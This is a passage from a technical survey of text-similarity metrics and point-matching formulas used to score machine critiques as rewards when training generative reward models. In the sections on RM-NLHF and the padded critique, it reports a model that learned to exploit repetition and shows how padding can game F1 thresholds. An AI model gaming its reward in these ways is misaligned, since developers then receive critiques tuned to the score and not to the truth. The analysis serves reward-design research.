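If encoders fail to capture stance because their training never required it, different training should help. *I love pineapple on pizza != I hate pineapple on pizza* (Ghafouri, Such and Suarez-Tangil, 2024) retrained all-mpnet-base-v2 on arguments from Kialo, a debate website where users post points for and against a claim. The training moved the embeddings of arguments on the same side closer together and those of opposing arguments further apart. The full experiment also appears in Ghafouri's doctoral thesis, *NLP-Driven Approaches to Measuring Online Polarization and Radicalization* (2024).

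Before retraining, the cosine similarities of agreeing pairs and opposing pairs had almost the same distribution, with a KL divergence of 0.004 (identical distributions have a divergence of zero). NV-Embed-v1, a much larger encoder that led the public rankings at the time, also failed to separate them. Retraining about 2% of the parameters raised the divergence to 0.44, while the correlation with human ratings of general similarity fell from 0.83 to 0.80. Retraining the whole network raised the divergence to 0.71, but the correlation fell to 0.63. Enough retraining on stance makes an encoder worse at detecting topic, and a measure of substantive agreement needs both.

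The improvement carried over to some other material. On a separate set of sentence pairs, the divergence between agreeing and contradictory pairs rose from 3.5 to 5.7. In a search of tweets by members of the US Congress, the share of results on the same side as the query rose from 76% to 91% for "Abortion is healthcare" and from 67% to 80% for "Abortion is murder". On Blair and colleagues' ordinary comments, the stance-aware encoder scored only slightly higher than the encoder Ghafouri and colleagues started with, at 58.5% against 57.8%.

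Truong and colleagues worked on negation and hedging instead. They had GPT-3.5 write negated and cautious versions of 31,000 sentences, then trained all-mpnet-base-v2 to place each sentence near its cautious versions and away from its negations. Before training, "Global warming is real" had a cosine similarity of 0.81 with the claim that it is a hoax and 0.78 with the claim that there is no doubt about it. After training, these similarities were 0.39 and 0.85. On NevIR, a search test in which pairs of queries differ by a negation, the score rose from 8.10% to 40.56% (random guessing scores 25%). The average on general tests fell slightly, from 58.79 to 57.14, but the score on ordinary search fell more, from 43.10 to 35.75.

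The encoder may not need retraining. Blair and colleagues left Sentence-T5-XL unchanged and used participants' votes on each topic to fit a linear map that picks out the directions in the vector that predict agreement. Using distances in that smaller space, they ranked 81.1% of the rewritten comments correctly without training on any of them. The original vectors therefore already contained information about stance, but plain cosine similarity obscured it. A similar map for critiques would need many pairs labelled as agreeing or disagreeing, and it might work only for the type of task it was trained on.

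Frias's attempted repairs worked much less well on new material. A formula that combined cosine with word overlap scored 0.75 (0.5 is chance) on the drift-guard material closest to its development, but only 0.53 on material from a separate writing session. A model trained to detect contradictions fell from 0.83 to 0.53. Anyone who adapts an encoder to critiques should therefore test it on annotators and tasks that were not used in the adaptation.

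### BERTScore, BLEURT and COMET

A single vector has to summarize a whole critique, so details such as which response has the wrong sample size are easily lost. BERTScore keeps a separate vector for every token, computed by a language model such as BERT so that it reflects the surrounding words. It then matches tokens greedily:

- recall: for each token of the human critique, take the highest cosine with any token of the machine critique, then average
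- precision: do the same for each token of the machine critique
- BERTScore F1: the harmonic mean of the two

If "wrong" in the human critique has a cosine of 0.7 with "misstates" in PARAPHRASE and less with every other token, it contributes 0.7 to the recall, whereas BLEU and ROUGE would give no credit for the match. This should raise PARAPHRASE's score, but REVERSAL should still score very high because nearly every token in it has an identical word in the human critique. The vectors for "A" and "B" will differ somewhat with their context, but they are only a few of the 27 or 28 tokens being averaged. The matching also doesn't account for how words relate to each other, so "wrong" may match "wrong" even when each applies to a different response.

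BLEURT and COMET replace the fixed formula with a trained network. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) classes both as regression metrics, unlike BLEU and BERTScore, which match pieces of text. Developers collect translations that people have rated and train the network to predict the ratings. If f(t, r) is the network's score for translation t and reference r, and y is the human rating, training reduces the average of (f(t, r) − y)². COMET also takes the source text as an input.

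Regression is attractive for critiques because people who rate translations mark down reversed meanings, which gives the network a training signal for detecting them. A word-overlap formula has no such signal. COMET's third input could in principle hold the two responses, so that the metric could check the sample size against them. But the ratings are of translations, and translation systems rarely swap "Response A" and "Response B". Frias also cites a 2023 study in which Anschütz and colleagues found learned metrics insensitive to negation. The natural remedy would be to train on rated pairs of critiques, but people would first have to rate how well the critiques in each pair agree.

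### Where reward training uses these scores

Several recent projects use text similarity as a GRPO reward, mostly to score answers. Chang and colleagues reward a model using the BLEU score of its answer against a reference answer. *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to speak as a film character. One of its four rewards is the BERTScore F1 between the model's line and a reference line.

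*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies embedding similarity to critiques. It is a Baidu method for training generative reward models without human labels. The model writes eight critiques of a pair of responses, each with a verdict. The training program then labels the pair by combining the majority verdict with the labels it gave the pair earlier in training. A verdict scores 1 if it matches this label and −1 if it contradicts it.

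The critiques earn a separate reward based on their similarity to each other. An encoder, Qwen3-4B-Embedding, turns each critique into a vector, and the program ranks the critiques by their cosine similarity to the others in the group. The highest-ranked critiques receive an extra 0.1 if their verdict matches the label. This bonus raised the average accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model on five tests from 72.2% to 73.5%, and that of a 4-billion-parameter model from 70.3% to 71.0%. The smaller model's gain came largely from JudgeBench, where its accuracy rose from 52.0% to 56.1%. Its accuracy on RewardBench fell from 81.4% to 80.3%.

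This calculation uses no human critique, so the bonus measures how consistent the model is with itself. That can be useful, since a reason that appears in most attempts is less likely to be a random slip, but it doesn't protect against errors the model makes regularly. In the French Revolution example, the annotator chose A because B contained historical errors. If seven of eight critiques chose A for its structure and called both responses accurate, the one that found the errors would probably be furthest from the rest and miss the bonus, even though it was the only one that gave the annotator's reason.

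GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within the group, so even a bonus of 0.1 beside a reward of 1 can have a large effect. Suppose all eight verdicts match the label and four critiques receive the bonus. Four outputs then earn 1.1 and four earn 1.0, so the standard deviation is 0.05 and the advantages are +1 and −1. When the model's verdicts on a pair are unanimous, the similarity ranking alone determines which critiques training reinforces.

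## What validation studies of text-similarity metrics found

A similarity score is useful as a reward only if it ranks critiques roughly as people would. Most studies have tested this on text other than critiques. For code reviews and written explanations, the kinds of text closest to critiques, word-overlap scores correlate with human ratings at 0.2 to 0.3. BERTScore and the better encoders reach about 0.3 to 0.4.

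### How researchers validate a metric

To validate a metric, researchers have people rate a set of texts and compute how closely the metric's scores follow the ratings. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the scores and ratings fit a straight line, while the Spearman correlation uses only their rank order. Researchers calculate both at two levels. At the system level, they average the scores for each system's texts and check whether the metric ranks the systems as people do. At the text level, they compare the metric's scores with the human ratings for individual texts.

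A metric can do well at the system level and badly at the text level. Suppose three critic models each write three critiques of the same pair of responses, and people rate every critique from 1 to 9 for agreement with the human critique.

| Critic model | Human ratings | Metric scores | Average of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 | 2 |
| Medium | 4, 5, 6 | 6, 5, 4 | 5 |
| Strong | 7, 8, 9 | 9, 8, 7 | 8 |

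The system-level correlation is 1. The correlation over all nine critiques is 0.80, because the metric correctly orders all 27 pairs of critiques from different models. But it incorrectly orders all nine pairs from the same model. A GRPO group contains only same-model pairs, since one model writes all the outputs for a prompt. If developers were training the medium model, its three critiques would get advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and the highest advantage would go to the critique that people rated lowest.

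The errors of real metrics are seldom so regular. They are partly random, and averaging reduces random error. Over 400 texts, the random error in a system's average score is a twentieth of that in a single score. This helps a developer choose between two systems, but it doesn't help GRPO, which computes every advantage from single scores.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the metric orders as people do, or 27 of 36 (75%) in the example. It depends on which pairs are included. In its yearly contest for translation metrics, the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares only translations of the same source text (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*). The equivalent for reward training would be to compare only critiques that one model wrote about the same responses.

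Ties complicate the count because people often give two texts the same rating, while a metric with several decimals almost never does. In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch and colleagues (2023) therefore allow three answers for each pair: the first text is better, the second is better, or they are tied. Researchers then choose a threshold for each metric and count any smaller difference in its scores as a tie. A metric used as a reward should also pass this kind of test, since GRPO magnifies tiny differences in reward.

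Counting pairs ignores how much better one text is than another, while Pearson correlations are sensitive to outliers. If nine translation systems are about equally good and a tenth is terrible, a metric that only separates the tenth from the rest will have a high correlation. Mathur and colleagues raised this problem in 2020. WMT now compares systems by "soft" pairwise accuracy, which gives more credit when the metric's scores and the human ratings provide similarly strong statistical evidence that one system is better. For single texts, *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) proposes Pairwise Difference Pearson, which correlates the score differences within pairs instead of the scores themselves.

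All of these statistics come from ordinary texts. To find rarer failures, researchers build challenge sets, such as pairs of a sound text and a copy with a planted error, and count how often the metric scores the sound one higher. The reversed comments of Blair and colleagues are one such set.

### Studies that graded agreement

The closest evidence comes from code review, in which a programmer comments on a colleague's proposed change. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Assessment of Code Review Generation Approaches*, took 1,291 such comments from open-source projects. They then collected comments on the same changes from four automated tools, 5,164 in all. Three of the researchers graded each machine comment against the human one:

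- 5: identical
- 4: equivalent, but in different words
- 3: correctly makes some of the same points
- 2: loosely related
- 1: unrelated

The graders assumed that the human comment was right and did not judge the code, so their grades measure agreement, which is what a process reward needs. But the scale has no grade for a comment that contradicts the human one, so the study can't show how the metrics would treat REVERSAL.

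| Method | Spearman correlation with the grades |
|---|---|
| METEOR (word overlap that also accepts synonyms) | 0.21 |
| BLEU | 0.22 |
| ROUGE | 0.25 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 (encoder) | 0.34 |
| text-embedding-3-large (encoder) | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o, with the grading scale in its instructions | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, with the same instructions | 0.49 |

The individual cases are much like PARAPHRASE. A human reviewer wrote "We don't need super here" and a tool wrote "Unnecessary call to super". The graders gave this a 4, but its BLEU score was only 17.5 out of 100. When the human comment was "swallow?" (about code that ignores an error) and the tool's was "stringbuilder?", the graders gave it a 1, but the BLEU score was 70.7 because the question mark made up half of each comment.

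The graders rated almost all the machine comments as bad, giving 91% of them a 1, so the correlations mostly reflect how well each method detects comments unrelated to the human one. GPT-4o gave exactly the same grade as the researchers in 80% of cases, which is less than the 91% that a program always answering 1 would have matched.

Jiang and colleagues also measured how well each method separates one grade from another, using a statistic that is 0 if two grades have the same distribution of scores and 1 if the scores are completely separate.

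| Grades compared | BLEU | text-embedding-3-large | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unrelated) and 4 (equivalent) | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| 3 (partly the same) and 4 (equivalent) | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

The encoder was as good as GPT-4o at separating equivalent comments from unrelated ones, but hardly better than BLEU at separating full agreement from partial agreement. Only 63 comments received a 3 and 49 received a 4, so the results in the second row are imprecise. That row is still more relevant to reward training, because critiques of the same two responses are seldom unrelated. None of the methods separated full from partial agreement well, including the two language models, although both models are now old.

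*On the Quality of AI-Generated Source Code Comments* (2024) also used human judgments of equivalence, comparing machine-written documentation with the original comments in the code. For comments on methods (single functions), BLEU did not distinguish those that needed major changes from those that were definitely equivalent. The highest human rating was "4+", ranked above "definitely equivalent". BLEU's Spearman correlation with the human scores was 0.25 without this category and 0.08 with it. The 4+ comments shared less wording with the originals, so BLEU gave them lower scores. A machine critique that improved on the annotator's might lose reward in the same way.

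*JUDGEBERT* (2025) tested metrics on legal sentences and their simplified versions, and found correlations with human ratings of preserved meaning ranging from −0.05 to 0.74. BERTScore had the second-highest correlation, but its score exceeded the human rating in 82% of cases. *JUDGEBERT* argues that scoring too high is worse than scoring too low because it lets bad simplifications through. In GRPO, this bias would matter if it were largest for the worst texts, but not if it were the same for all texts.

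### Explanations

Studies of explanations provide less direct evidence, because they usually ask people whether an explanation is good rather than whether it agrees with a reference. In *e-ViL*, Kayser and colleagues (2021) had four models answer questions about images and explain their answers. Annotators first answered each question themselves, then said whether the model's explanation justified its answer. All 3,566 explanations in the study were for correct answers, so a metric couldn't score well just by detecting wrong ones. This restriction resembles training methods that give a process reward only when the verdict is right.

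The table gives Spearman correlations between the ratings and each explanation's similarity to a reference from the dataset. VQA-X contains questions about photographs, and VCR contains questions about scenes from films. In e-SNLI-VE, the task is to decide whether a statement fits an image.

| Metric | All | VQA-X | e-SNLI-VE | VCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
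| BLEURT | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| METEOR | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| BERTScore | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

If both sets of scores followed a normal distribution, a metric with a correlation of 0.29 would rank two random explanations in the same order as the human raters about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. BERTScore would do so about 55% of the time on VCR. BLEU and ROUGE had no statistically significant relationship with the ratings on VCR.

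Kayser and colleagues suggest that VCR is harder because its explanations are more complex and speculative, so there are more ways to explain the same thing. Critiques of long responses probably resemble VCR explanations more than VQA-X ones. The references were also imperfect, and annotators gave them an average of only 79 out of 100.

BERTScore and BLEURT also did better than word overlap in a 2021 study by Clinciu and colleagues, which used explanations of Bayesian networks (diagrams of probable causes and effects). *Chain of Explanation* (2022) found that the same two metrics correlated better than word overlap with ratings of informativeness and clarity for explanations of why a post is hateful, but it adds little evidence because it used only 68 explanations.

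Text-similarity metrics may correlate with human judgments partly because they track grammar. *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck* (2022) had people judge explanations separately on grammar, sufficiency and conciseness. BLEU and BERTScore agreed well with the votes on grammar but clearly disagreed with those on sufficiency and conciseness. Current reward models nearly always write grammatical critiques, so a metric whose correlation comes from grammar would barely distinguish between them.

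### Reviews of scientific papers

Peer reviews are longer than the HelpSteer3 critiques, but two sound reviews can likewise make different points. *TreeReview* (2025) tested BERTScore on machine-written reviews of 80 papers from two machine-learning conferences. Reviews from each of seven methods scored between 83.9 and 85.3 on average against human reviews of the same papers. The scores fell by only 1.8 to 2.6 points when the researchers compared each machine review with human reviews of a different paper.

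A review of the wrong paper gets almost the same BERTScore as a review of the right one, so most of the score reflects only that both texts are reviews. GRPO would cancel this shared part. But if writing about the right paper raises the score by only about two points, making the right criticism of it probably raises it by less, and differences in wording could easily hide that increase.

For lists of separate comments, *TreeReview* used a finer measure, which scores each machine comment by its highest embedding cosine similarity to any comment by a given human reviewer. On this measure, the *TreeReview* system and a simple prompt asking for weaknesses had nearly equal F1 scores, 48.8 and 48.1. When Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the comments instead, 32.1% of the system's comments agreed with a human one, compared with 9.5% for the simple prompt. These results don't show which measure is right. Another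 comparison gives slight evidence against the embeddings. They scored a rival system, MARG, slightly higher than *TreeReview*, but experienced reviewers who compared the comments on 20 papers preferred *TreeReview*'s by 57.5% to 42.5%. However, those reviewers were judging quality rather than agreement with human comments.

Human reviews of the same paper also have low similarity to each other. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports BERTScores of only about 12 to 18 between them, apparently on a rescaled version of the metric. In the same study, the review system whose emphasis differed most from that of human reviewers still had a high ROUGE-1 score, which counts shared single words. The researchers think this is because the system used the same technical terms as the human reviewers. A reward based on ROUGE-1 would thus reward a system for using the topic's vocabulary.

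Sound reviews can differ, so *Can We Automate Scientific Reviewing?* (2021) compares a machine review with each human review and keeps the highest score instead of the average. One could do the same with HelpSteer3, which has three critiques for most pairs. A machine critique would then not be penalized for agreeing with only one annotator, but it would also get full credit if that annotator was wrong.

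### Translation

Researchers have validated text-similarity metrics most thoroughly on translations. BLEU was the standard metric for many years, although its limits were well known. *CRScore* (2024), which proposes a metric for code reviews, cites a 2018 review by Reiter on BLEU's low validity. Reiter concluded that the evidence supported using BLEU to diagnose problems in translation systems, but not to judge individual texts or anything other than translation. Using BLEU as a training reward for critiques would go against both conclusions, because it would score individual texts that aren't translations.

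The 2025 WMT contest covered 16 language pairs, with translations from about 20 systems for each. For most pairs, annotators marked the errors in each translation and then scored it from 0 to 100. The 2026 figures below are from *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team that reproduces WMT's results for eight language pairs.

| Metric | 2025, systems | 2025, single texts | 2026, systems | 2026, single texts |
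|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF (shared character sequences) | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| BERTScore | 0.770 | 0.553 | 0.858 | 0.496 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.489 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | – | – | 0.924 | 0.736 |

In the 2025 results, GPT-4.1 was the best of all entrants at ranking systems, but it did worse on single texts than chrF, which doesn't take meaning into account. It also did slightly worse on them than a control program that was given only the translation, without the source text or a reference (0.489 against 0.494). Lavie and colleagues call the text-level result surprising and mention the difficulty and length of the texts as possible reasons. Another may be that language models tend to give round scores such as 85 or 90, which produces ties where people saw a difference.

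In 2026 the language models led at both levels. This does not necessarily mean the models had improved, because WMT also changed the text-level statistic and the references. It replaced pairwise accuracy with Pairwise Difference Pearson, so the single-text columns are not comparable between the two years. According to the task description for WMT26 (2026), the 2026 references were machine translations that people had edited or a program had selected, whereas professional translators had written the 2025 references from scratch.

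Optimizing for a metric can also change how valid it appears. Some entrants in the 2025 translation contest had tuned their systems to raise metric scores. When Lavie and colleagues repeated the system-level comparison on a selection meant to correct for this, COMET-22's agreement with human judgments rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while chrF's barely changed (0.789 to 0.786). COMET-22 had probably overrated the tuned systems. A correlation measured before training may therefore be a poor guide to how a metric will perform once a model is maximizing it.

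Challenge sets from several research teams exposed further weaknesses in 2025. Metrics gave unstable scores to very poor translations and sometimes gave high scores to fluent translations unrelated to the source, which closely resemble GENERIC.

Human ratings are noisy too, which limits how high any of these correlations can go. If half of the variation in people's ratings reflects real differences between texts, even a perfect metric can't correlate with those ratings above √0.5, or about 0.71. In *Hy-MT3*, ten professional annotators scored the same 651 translations from 0 to 100, and their scores for a given translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points. TransRubric, the paper's evaluator based on language models, varied by 3.3 points over ten runs.

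Despite that stability, TransRubric agreed with the final expert scores in only 59.9% of cases when it chose between two translations of the same text. Seven of the ten annotators agreed less often, even though the experts had derived the final scores from the annotators' scores. Small differences in quality are hard for anyone to rank, and the critiques in a GRPO group often differ only slightly.

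### Summaries and dialogue

A summary must keep a text's main points but can omit others, so it allows more variation than a translation. *BERTScore* (2019), which introduced the metric, includes a test on shortened texts that people had rated for grammar and for how well they kept the original meaning. The Pearson correlations with the meaning ratings were 0.46 for BLEU, 0.51 for ROUGE-L and 0.58 for BERTScore F1.

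BERTScore's recall alone did better still on meaning, at 0.64, while its precision reached only 0.36. Precision did better than recall on grammar. The result for meaning makes sense, since recall measures how much of the reference has a counterpart in the new text. For critiques, however, recall would favor PADDED, because extra remarks can raise it but never lower it by much.

Replies in a conversation vary even more. In the best-known study, Liu and colleagues (2016) found that metrics borrowed from translation correlated very weakly or not at all with human ratings of replies. *Out of the BLEU* (2022), a paper on metrics for computer code, gives dialogue as an example of a field that adopted BLEU before anyone had shown it worked there.

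### How far the results apply to critiques

The dialogue and VCR results suggest the main reason for caution about the translation figures. Good translations of the same text differ mostly in wording, because translators have roughly one meaning to preserve, but good critiques of the same work can also differ in content. Most similarity metrics give a machine critique a low score whether it makes the human's criticism in other words, makes a different but valid criticism, or is wrong.

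Most of the studies also asked people whether a text was good. A critique can be good without agreeing with the reference, as NEW POINT is, so a metric could match human ratings of quality very closely and still measure agreement badly.

The language models that lead the 2026 translation results judged translations from the source text, without a reference translation. Judging a critique without a human critique to compare it with seems to be harder, at least for the cheaper model in the Qwen-Character team's small test. The 2026 results are therefore good evidence that language models can evaluate translations, but only weak evidence that they can tell whether two critiques agree.

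The code-review grades are the most relevant to critique matching because they measure agreement between critical comments. They are strong enough evidence to rule out word overlap as a measure of substantive agreement. They also suggest that embeddings are useful for rejecting irrelevant critiques but much less useful for ranking relevant ones. But the comments were short and most made a single point, so they resemble individual points in a critique more than whole critiques.

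A better test would sample critiques from the model that developers intend to train, eight for each of a few hundred pairs of responses. People could rank each group of eight by agreement with the human critique, and developers could then compute the metric's pairwise accuracy within the groups, including ties. GRPO makes these same comparisons, so a metric that performs near chance on them would add mostly noise to training, even if it ranks whole systems well.

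## Matching critiques point by point

Point-by-point matching compares the judgements in two critiques instead of their wording. A language model splits each critique into critique points, a matcher pairs machine points with human points that make the same judgement, and a formula turns the pairs into a score. PARAPHRASE scores high and REVERSAL scores zero under every formula. The formulas differ mainly in how they treat unmatched machine points, some of which are padding while others point out real faults that the annotator never mentioned.

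The forerunner was MetaCritique, which Sun and colleagues published in 2024. Wang and colleagues, in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, cite it as an inspiration for breaking critiques into single points. Four methods for training generative reward models used some form of the procedure in 2026:

- RM-NLHF (January), by Wang and colleagues of the Qwen-Character team
- rationale consistency (February), from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*
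- R-Align (February), by Lai and colleagues
- EnGRICH (October), by Li and colleagues

### Splitting critiques into points

In one HelpSteer3 conversation, a user asked in which season of the television series *Continuum* people have their minds wiped for not paying taxes. Three annotators commented on two answers, and GPT-5 reduced their comments to four points for the rationale-consistency method: Response 1 includes an irrelevant detail about a character's father, while Response 2 invents an investigation into mysterious deaths, wrongly describes the mind-wiping as a form of debt collection, and is wordy and confusing.

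GPT-5 also listed what it had left out. It dropped the statement that Response 1 was better and the remark that a response was "perfectly helpful" as subjective, and the remark that a response had identified the right episode for lack of detail. Its instructions were to keep only specific problems that someone could fix, merge duplicates and ignore conflicting statements. It could also use the annotators' longer feedback to make a vague remark more specific, so the final list may be more precise than the short justification.

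In the drug-study example, these rules would keep the criticisms of B's wrong sample size and A's excess length but drop the praise of A for giving the correct figure. Little is lost, since the two remarks about sample size describe the same contrast. But if the annotator had preferred A because it was funnier, a list of problems might leave out the reason for the choice.

RM-NLHF instead filters points by importance. GPT-5 mini counts only the "key arguments" in each critique, meaning reasons strong enough to justify the choice on their own. If the human critique identifies a fatal error, such as a critical factual mistake, that error becomes the only human point. The number of points therefore depends on which errors GPT-5 mini classifies as fatal.

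The methods also handle repetition differently. In RM-NLHF, a machine critique that makes the same point several times scores zero, a rule the researchers added after a model learned to exploit repetition. Rationale consistency avoids most of the problem by instructing the reward model to write its critique as a list of specific reasons, in order of importance, without repeating itself. When Li and colleagues test finished reward models, they count every repetition and every piece of vague praise as a separate machine point, so each one lowers precision.

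### Pairing the points

A matcher has to decide which points make the same judgement and also which pairs to count. Suppose a human writes that B gets the sample size wrong (H1) and mistakes a correlation for a cause (H2). The machine writes that B misreports both the participants and the meaning of the result (M1), and that B's sample size should be 120 (M2). A matcher using quarter-point steps might give these scores:

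| | H1: sample size | H2: cause |
|---|---|---|
| M1: misreports both | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| M2: should be 120 | 1 | 0 |

Each point can appear in only one pair. Pairing M1 with H1 leaves M2 with H2, for a total of 0.75. Pairing M1 with H2 and M2 with H1 gives 1.5. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* defines its score by the pairing with the highest total, so the order in which the matcher considers the points should not affect the result.

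The researchers' published instructions for the matcher are looser than this definition. The matcher picks the single best machine point for each human point, so two human points can have the same partner. A program can remove the duplicate afterwards, but it can't substitute the second-best partner because the matcher didn't record one. Li and colleagues have the matcher score every possible pair, as in the table, and use an ordinary program to choose the pairs.

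What the matcher can read also varies.

| Method | Source of the reference points | What the matcher reads |
|---|---|---|
| RM-NLHF | The human critique, split during scoring | The two critiques |
| Rationale consistency | The human critiques, split in advance | The two lists of points |
| R-Align | A reference critique written by Gemini 3 Pro | Both critiques, the prompt and the responses |
| EnGRICH | A trained model's list of key points | The list, the machine critique, the prompt and the responses |

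A matcher that reads only the critiques cannot check whether an unmatched point is true. The source of the reference points also affects what the score measures. R-Align's references for HelpSteer3 merge several people's critiques. For datasets that have only preference labels, Gemini 3 Pro writes a justification for the given label, so the score measures agreement with Gemini 3 Pro rather than with a person. A model that learned from human critiques writes EnGRICH's lists of one to five key points from the prompt and the two responses.

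### The formulas

Let h be the number of human points, g the number of machine points and t the number of matched pairs.

**RM-NLHF.** Precision is t/g and recall is t/h, so

F1 = 2t / (g + h)

The process reward is 1 if F1 is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. A correct verdict earns 1 plus λ times the process reward, where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. A wrong verdict earns 0, and an answer in the wrong format earns −1.

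The threshold makes the reward insensitive to most differences in F1 and very sensitive to small ones near 0.5. Suppose all eight verdicts in a GRPO group are correct, and seven critiques have an F1 of 0.55 while one has 0.46. The seven each get an advantage of 0.38, and the eighth gets −2.65. λ doesn't affect these advantages because GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

**Rationale consistency.** For evaluation, Wang and colleagues use "soft" recall, which gives partial credit:

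soft recall = S / h

Here S is the sum of the match scores in the best one-to-one pairing. A model's rationale consistency is its average soft recall over all examples. Longer lists would tend to score higher on recall alone, so every evaluated model has to give the same number of reasons, for example five.

There is no such limit in training, where average precision replaces soft recall:

average precision = (1/h) × Σ P@k

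The sum includes only the positions k in the machine's list that hold a matched point, and P@k is the share of the first k points that are matched. For example, if the human made two points and they appear first and third in the machine's list, P@k is 1/1 and 2/3 at those positions, and average precision is 0.83. The total reward is average precision if the verdict is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

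The researchers chose this formula to encourage models to put the most important reasons first. It does so only in part. It rewards putting matched points before unmatched ones, but swapping two matched points doesn't change the score. As defined, the formula also ignores partial credit, so a vague reason that the matcher scores at 0.25 counts as much in training as a complete match.

In **R-Align**, the matcher identifies the decisive factors in the reference critique, checks whether the machine critique explicitly identifies them, and answers "Correct" or "Incorrect". The reward is 1 if both this answer and the verdict on the responses are correct, and 0 otherwise. The matcher therefore mostly decides which points matter. A machine critique that says only "B gets the sample size wrong" would probably pass if the matcher treats that as the decisive factor. The same critique would have an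 F1 of 0.5, just below RM-NLHF's threshold.

**EnGRICH.** With m, u and e again standing for the numbers of matched, missing and misstated key points, Li and colleagues define

precision = m / (m + e)

recall = m / (m + u + e)

Keypoint-F1 = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

If two of three points match, Keypoint-F1 is 0.67 when the third is misstated and 0.8 when it is missing, because a misstated point lowers precision as well as recall. A critique with a correct verdict receives a reward of 1 plus half its Keypoint-F1. The researchers subtract the group's average from each reward but do not divide by the standard deviation, so small random differences between scores stay small.

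This "precision" is the share of the key points addressed in the machine critique that are stated correctly, not the share of machine points that match a human point. The formula does not include g, the number of machine points.

The methods also differ in how they combine the process reward with the verdict. If a critique reaches the right verdict for a reason missing from the reference, RM-NLHF and EnGRICH still give it a reward of 1, while Rationale consistency and R-Align give it 0, the same as a wrong verdict.

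### Scores for the drug-study critiques

The following table assumes that all three human points count as core points, that EnGRICH's list contains exactly those three, and that each match is complete. PADDED appears twice, once with the human's points at the beginning of its list of ten and once with them at the end. The last two rows combine PARAPHRASE with the true criticism in NEW POINT, that B mistakes correlation for cause.

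| Machine critique | F1 | Soft recall | Average precision | R-Align | Keypoint-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARAPHRASE | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| REVERSAL | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GENERIC | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PADDED, human points first | 0.46 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PADDED, human points last | 0.46 | 1 | 0.22 | 1 | 1 |
| NEW POINT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PARAPHRASE, then NEW POINT | 0.86 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
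| NEW POINT, then PARAPHRASE | 0.86 | 1 | 0.64 | 1 | 1 |

All the formulas rank PARAPHRASE above REVERSAL and GENERIC, whereas word overlap ranked REVERSAL first. The formulas would also give a score of zero to a critique that reached the annotator's verdict but reversed all of the annotator's reasons.

PADDED separates the formulas. Three of its ten points match, so its precision is 0.3 and its recall is 1:

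F1 = (2 × 3) / (10 + 3) = 0.46

This is just below RM-NLHF's threshold, so the process reward is 0. With five extra points instead of seven, F1 would be 0.55 and PADDED would receive the full process reward. In general, a critique that covers all h human points can add up to 2h − 1 unmatched ones and still receive the full reward.

Average precision depends on where the extra points are in the ranking. If the three human points come first, P@k is 1 at each of their positions. The seven later points add nothing to the sum and do not change earlier terms, so the score is 1 no matter how many follow. If the human points come last, the terms are 1/8, 2/9 and 3/10, and the score is their mean, 0.22.

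A strict matcher might not give PARAPHRASE scores of 1, because it omits the figure of 120 and the 50-word limit. On the quarter-point scale, the matcher might give 0.75 to each of the two human points that contain these details, for a soft recall of 0.83. EnGRICH's instructions are stricter still, because they count a partly covered point as missing. If the matcher treated both details as essential, Keypoint-F1 would fall to 0.5.

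RM-NLHF's rule about fatal errors could do more damage. The user asked for the sample size, so a matcher might well classify a wrong sample size as fatal, which would leave only one point in the human critique. If the matcher still counted three key arguments in PARAPHRASE, F1 would be 2/(3 + 1) = 0.5, and the best of the five critiques would get no process reward. If it treated the length as minor and counted two, F1 would be 0.67 and PARAPHRASE would get the full process reward. Both counts are defensible, so the reward for the same critique could change from one run of the matcher to the next.

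### Padding and true points that people omitted

A formula that penalizes padding also penalizes true points that people left out. Adding the causal criticism to PARAPHRASE lowers F1 from 1 to 0.86, and adding a remark about A's formal tone would lower it by the same amount. A formula that ignores unmatched points penalizes neither addition. Changing the weights cannot solve this problem, because the formula counts unmatched points without accounting for whether they are true or important.

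RM-NLHF's restriction to core points reduces the penalty for trivial additions, when it should reduce the penalty for important ones. A careful matcher would not count most of PADDED's extra remarks as key arguments, so PADDED's F1 could rise from 0.46 back towards 1. But a false causal claim in a summary of a drug study is serious enough to decide the choice, so criticising it would add an unmatched point if the human critique didn't mention it. The threshold softens this effect when the human made three points, because one extra point rarely brings F1 down to 0.5. It helps much less when the human critique has been reduced to a single fatal error. A machine critique that names that error and two other decisive faults has an F1 of 0.5 and receives no process reward.

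Average precision allows true additions, provided that the machine puts them last. If the causal criticism comes first, the human points move to second, third and fourth place, and the score is

(1/2 + 2/3 + 3/4) / 3 = 0.64

A reward model whose critique began by naming the causal error as the worst fault in either response would lose more than a third of its reward. Training would teach it to begin with whatever annotators usually mention. This may suit a developer who wants to predict preferences, but it could make the critiques less useful for finding what is wrong with the responses.

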